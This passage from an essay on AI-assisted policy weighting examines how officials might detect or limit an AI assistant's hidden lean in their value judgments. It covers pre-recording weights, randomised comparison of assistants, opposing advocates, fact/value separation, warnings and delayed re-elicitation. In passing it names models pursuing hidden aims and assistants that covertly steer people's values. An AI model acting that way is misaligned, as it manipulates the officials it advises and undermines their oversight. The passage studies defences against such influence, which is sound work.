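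Value weights don't get the kind of test that exposes such errors in many fields. The next storm, for example, may show that an engineer underestimated the surge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has overcome many bad judgements through repeated testing, though this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

Officials could try splitting the question into pieces that are easier to check. To put a price on preventing a death, they might ask what other agencies spend to do it, what people pay to reduce their own risks, and what hospitals could do with the money. An AI could answer each question, and a person could check the answers. But someone would still have to decide how much a survey of what people pay should count on this coast.

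In a similar example from AI safety, Bowkis and colleagues consider the task of judging how relevant an experiment on a specially built test model is to whether a new model is pursuing hidden aims. They argue that splitting a task is still worthwhile if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that holds is an open question.

Combining the pieces can also be hard. If three studies all give $10m because they rely on the same wage data, together they deserve little more trust than one alone. An official who treats them as independent will be too confident. The same problem arises when three AI assistants that share their training agree.

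### Recording weights before the advice

Officials could write down their weights, with reasons, before seeing an AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to make a decision before seeing its advice. But this doesn't prevent influence. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants first stated their answers and confidence, yet after the conversation they still raised the probability they gave to the model's answer from about 53% to 81%.

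A record shows how much an official has changed a weight, so someone can ask why. A large change doesn't prove manipulation, because an official who learns about the $33m and cuts the weight on deaths averted from 0.5 to 0.23 may be correcting a mistake.

Records from many people can reveal more. Developers could randomly assign people to one of two assistants, both of which explain the prices that weights imply, and compare the average weights people end up with. Velez and colleagues measured influence on opinion through random assignment without having to know which opinion was right. Suppose the weights that people put on cost have a standard deviation of 0.1, and one assistant pulls them up by 0.05, enough to bring the two flood plans level. By a common rule of thumb, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the pull with

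16 × (0.1 / 0.05)² = 64

people in each group. Few ministries could spare 128 officials, but members of the public could take part instead.

This test partly answers the worry that no answer key exists, because it can expose a lean without one. It can't show which assistant is at fault, or whether that assistant persuaded people with good reasons or bad ones. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out. If both assistants lean the same way, the test will find nothing.

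### Opposing assistants and separate systems

An official could also hear one assistant argue for a higher price and another for a lower one. In a similar test, Jain and colleagues showed people an AI's arguments for and against the accuracy of each sentence. People didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people without help, perhaps because there was so much text that they ignored it. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, seeing both sides helped only when the model was wrong. That is still useful when an adviser has a hidden bias, because the official needs to guard against the adviser's mistakes.

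Opposing assistants can overlook the same thing, especially if they come from the same developer. If neither mentions the families who would lose their village, the official will hear them argue over a list of attributes that leaves those families out. The official may also settle halfway between two prices that the assistants chose. Limits on length might stop one side from winning by saying more, although in *Just the Facts* an AI instructed to be brief almost certainly kept at least half of its effect.

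Another option is to use separate systems for facts and values. The assistant that discusses weights would be given the attributes and the ends of their scales, but not how each plan performs. Without data showing that Plan B saves more wetland, it couldn't adjust the weights to favour B. Its advice could still favour wetland in general.

Officials can't keep facts and values apart for ever, because they need to see what their weights imply before they settle on them. They could record a first set of weights, calculate the scores in a spreadsheet, and then explain any change they make. If one AI system reports facts and another discusses values, the two would also have to be truly different, because two copies of one model would probably lean the same way.

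Warnings take less effort, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also helped. But *Just the Facts* detected no drop in persuasion when people knew the AI would try to persuade them. Developers also can't disclose a lean they don't know about.

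### Asking again after a delay

Setting the weights again some months later, without the AI, would also give its influence time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A delay that long would remove most of the influence of a single conversation, but a few weeks might not be enough. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days.

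A delay can also undo good advice. An official who learned in March that 0.5 meant $33m a life may have forgotten this by December and write 0.5 again. To guard against this, the official could reread a short list of the facts and prices from the first session, checked by someone else, without rereading the AI's arguments. If the official then chose much the same weights as in the first session, those weights would probably be the official's own. If the official instead returned to the weights they held before the advice, the AI's arguments had probably influenced them more than the facts had.

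This works only if the official spends the months in between away from the AI's influence. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day never has that time away, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. A government that has to approve a sea wall this year also can't wait ten months. It would have to use its current weights for this wall and repeat the exercise before deciding about the next stretch of coast.
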